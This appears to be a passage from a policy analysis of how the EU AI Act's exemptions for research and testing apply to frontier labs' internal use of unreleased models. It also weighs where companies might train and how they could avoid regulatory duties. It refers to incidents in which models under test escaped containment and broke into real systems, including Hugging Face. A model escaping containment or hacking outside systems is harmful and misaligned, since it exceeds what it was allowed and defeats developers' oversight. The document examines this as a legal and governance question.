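The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) combines these provisions with the definition of a provider, which also depends on market placement. On this reading, the duties to test, report incidents and secure a model apply only once the model is on the EU market.

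Pistillo offers a more demanding reading. According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start), a developer places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Internal use nearly always involves building the model into a system, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. If engineers in a Paris office use an unreleased model as a coding agent, the duties could therefore apply before the developer sells anything.

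On this reading, Article 2(8) protects only the period before a company starts using the model. A security test on an unused prototype would be exempt, while the same test on a model that staff in Europe already relied on might not be. Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, and compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. A small model built to study deception would probably qualify, but a model that helps build the company's next product probably would not.

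The same recital complicates this reading because it exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that exemption for a research model. The Commission could answer that a model used to build commercial models is essential to the company's products, and that hacking another organisation may affect people's rights.

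Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The break-ins reached real systems, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately, outside a simulated environment, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore argue that the break-ins were not such testing because they intended to keep the models contained, though it would be odd if a failed containment left a company with fewer duties than a planned experiment.

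The European Commission has stronger grounds when the model is being prepared for the European market. In July it stated that the Act requires companies to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the market. Testing a model for that purpose is part of complying with Article 55, so careless testing could breach it. Stanciuc reports a similar argument from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

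*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The Commission has a reasonable case for requiring a report if the model was on sale in the EU, was intended for sale there, or was used by staff there. Its case is weakest for a research model used only in San Francisco, and such models are the most likely to be more advanced than any a regulator has seen.

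If the courts accept the broader reading, location will matter more for internal use than for training or storage. A company could avoid the duties by denying its European offices access to an unreleased model and keeping the results of its work out of the EU. Under the narrower reading, it would not need to do either. Huxiu suggests that lawmakers may eventually create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies still training or testing models, with duties to monitor them and report security incidents before any sale.

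### Which moves pay, and for whom

Moving training would save the San Francisco company nothing on the six duties, because it would have to pay for compliance wherever it trained. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing some AI systems and models into line with the AI Act costs up to €400,000. Frontier duties are broader, but even if they cost fifty times as much, or €20 million a year, that would be only about 5 percent of the cost of renting chips for the Johor run, which is roughly $400 million at $2 an hour per chip.

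The price of electricity, by contrast, depends on location. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the run takes about 290 million kilowatt-hours, so a price difference of two cents per kilowatt-hour changes its cost by nearly $6 million. Malaysia could offer that saving, or faster access to land and power, without offering a weaker safety law.

A company with $10 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose $2 billion a year by leaving the EU permanently. In return, it would avoid compliance costs of perhaps €20 million and a maximum fine of $300 million for a breach. Delaying a release by two or three months costs much less, and may be worthwhile when a company is unsure what the Commission will accept.

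A developer with few Western customers, such as a Gulf or Chinese company that sells mainly at home and in Southeast Asia, gives up little by avoiding the EU and the United States. It does not have to move to escape their duties, and it can train in a host country without taking on new ones, though the American chip rule limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent there.

If Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand all required incident reports from companies selling there, a company that depended on Southeast Asian customers could not avoid the duty without losing them. If only Malaysia required the reports, and only for models trained on its territory, the company could train in Thailand and still sell in Malaysia. Duties tied to where a company's customers are would therefore be harder to escape than duties tied to where it trains, especially as more countries adopt them.

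Even the largest developers could gain from host countries' weak rules when they use models internally. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can run an unreleased model for a company's own research, and the EU's authority over that model is uncertain. California's rules still apply to a California company, but a developer based elsewhere might have no safety duties anywhere. Malaysia could regulate the model because the machines are on its territory, but its proposed AI bill may not cover models used only by a company's staff abroad.
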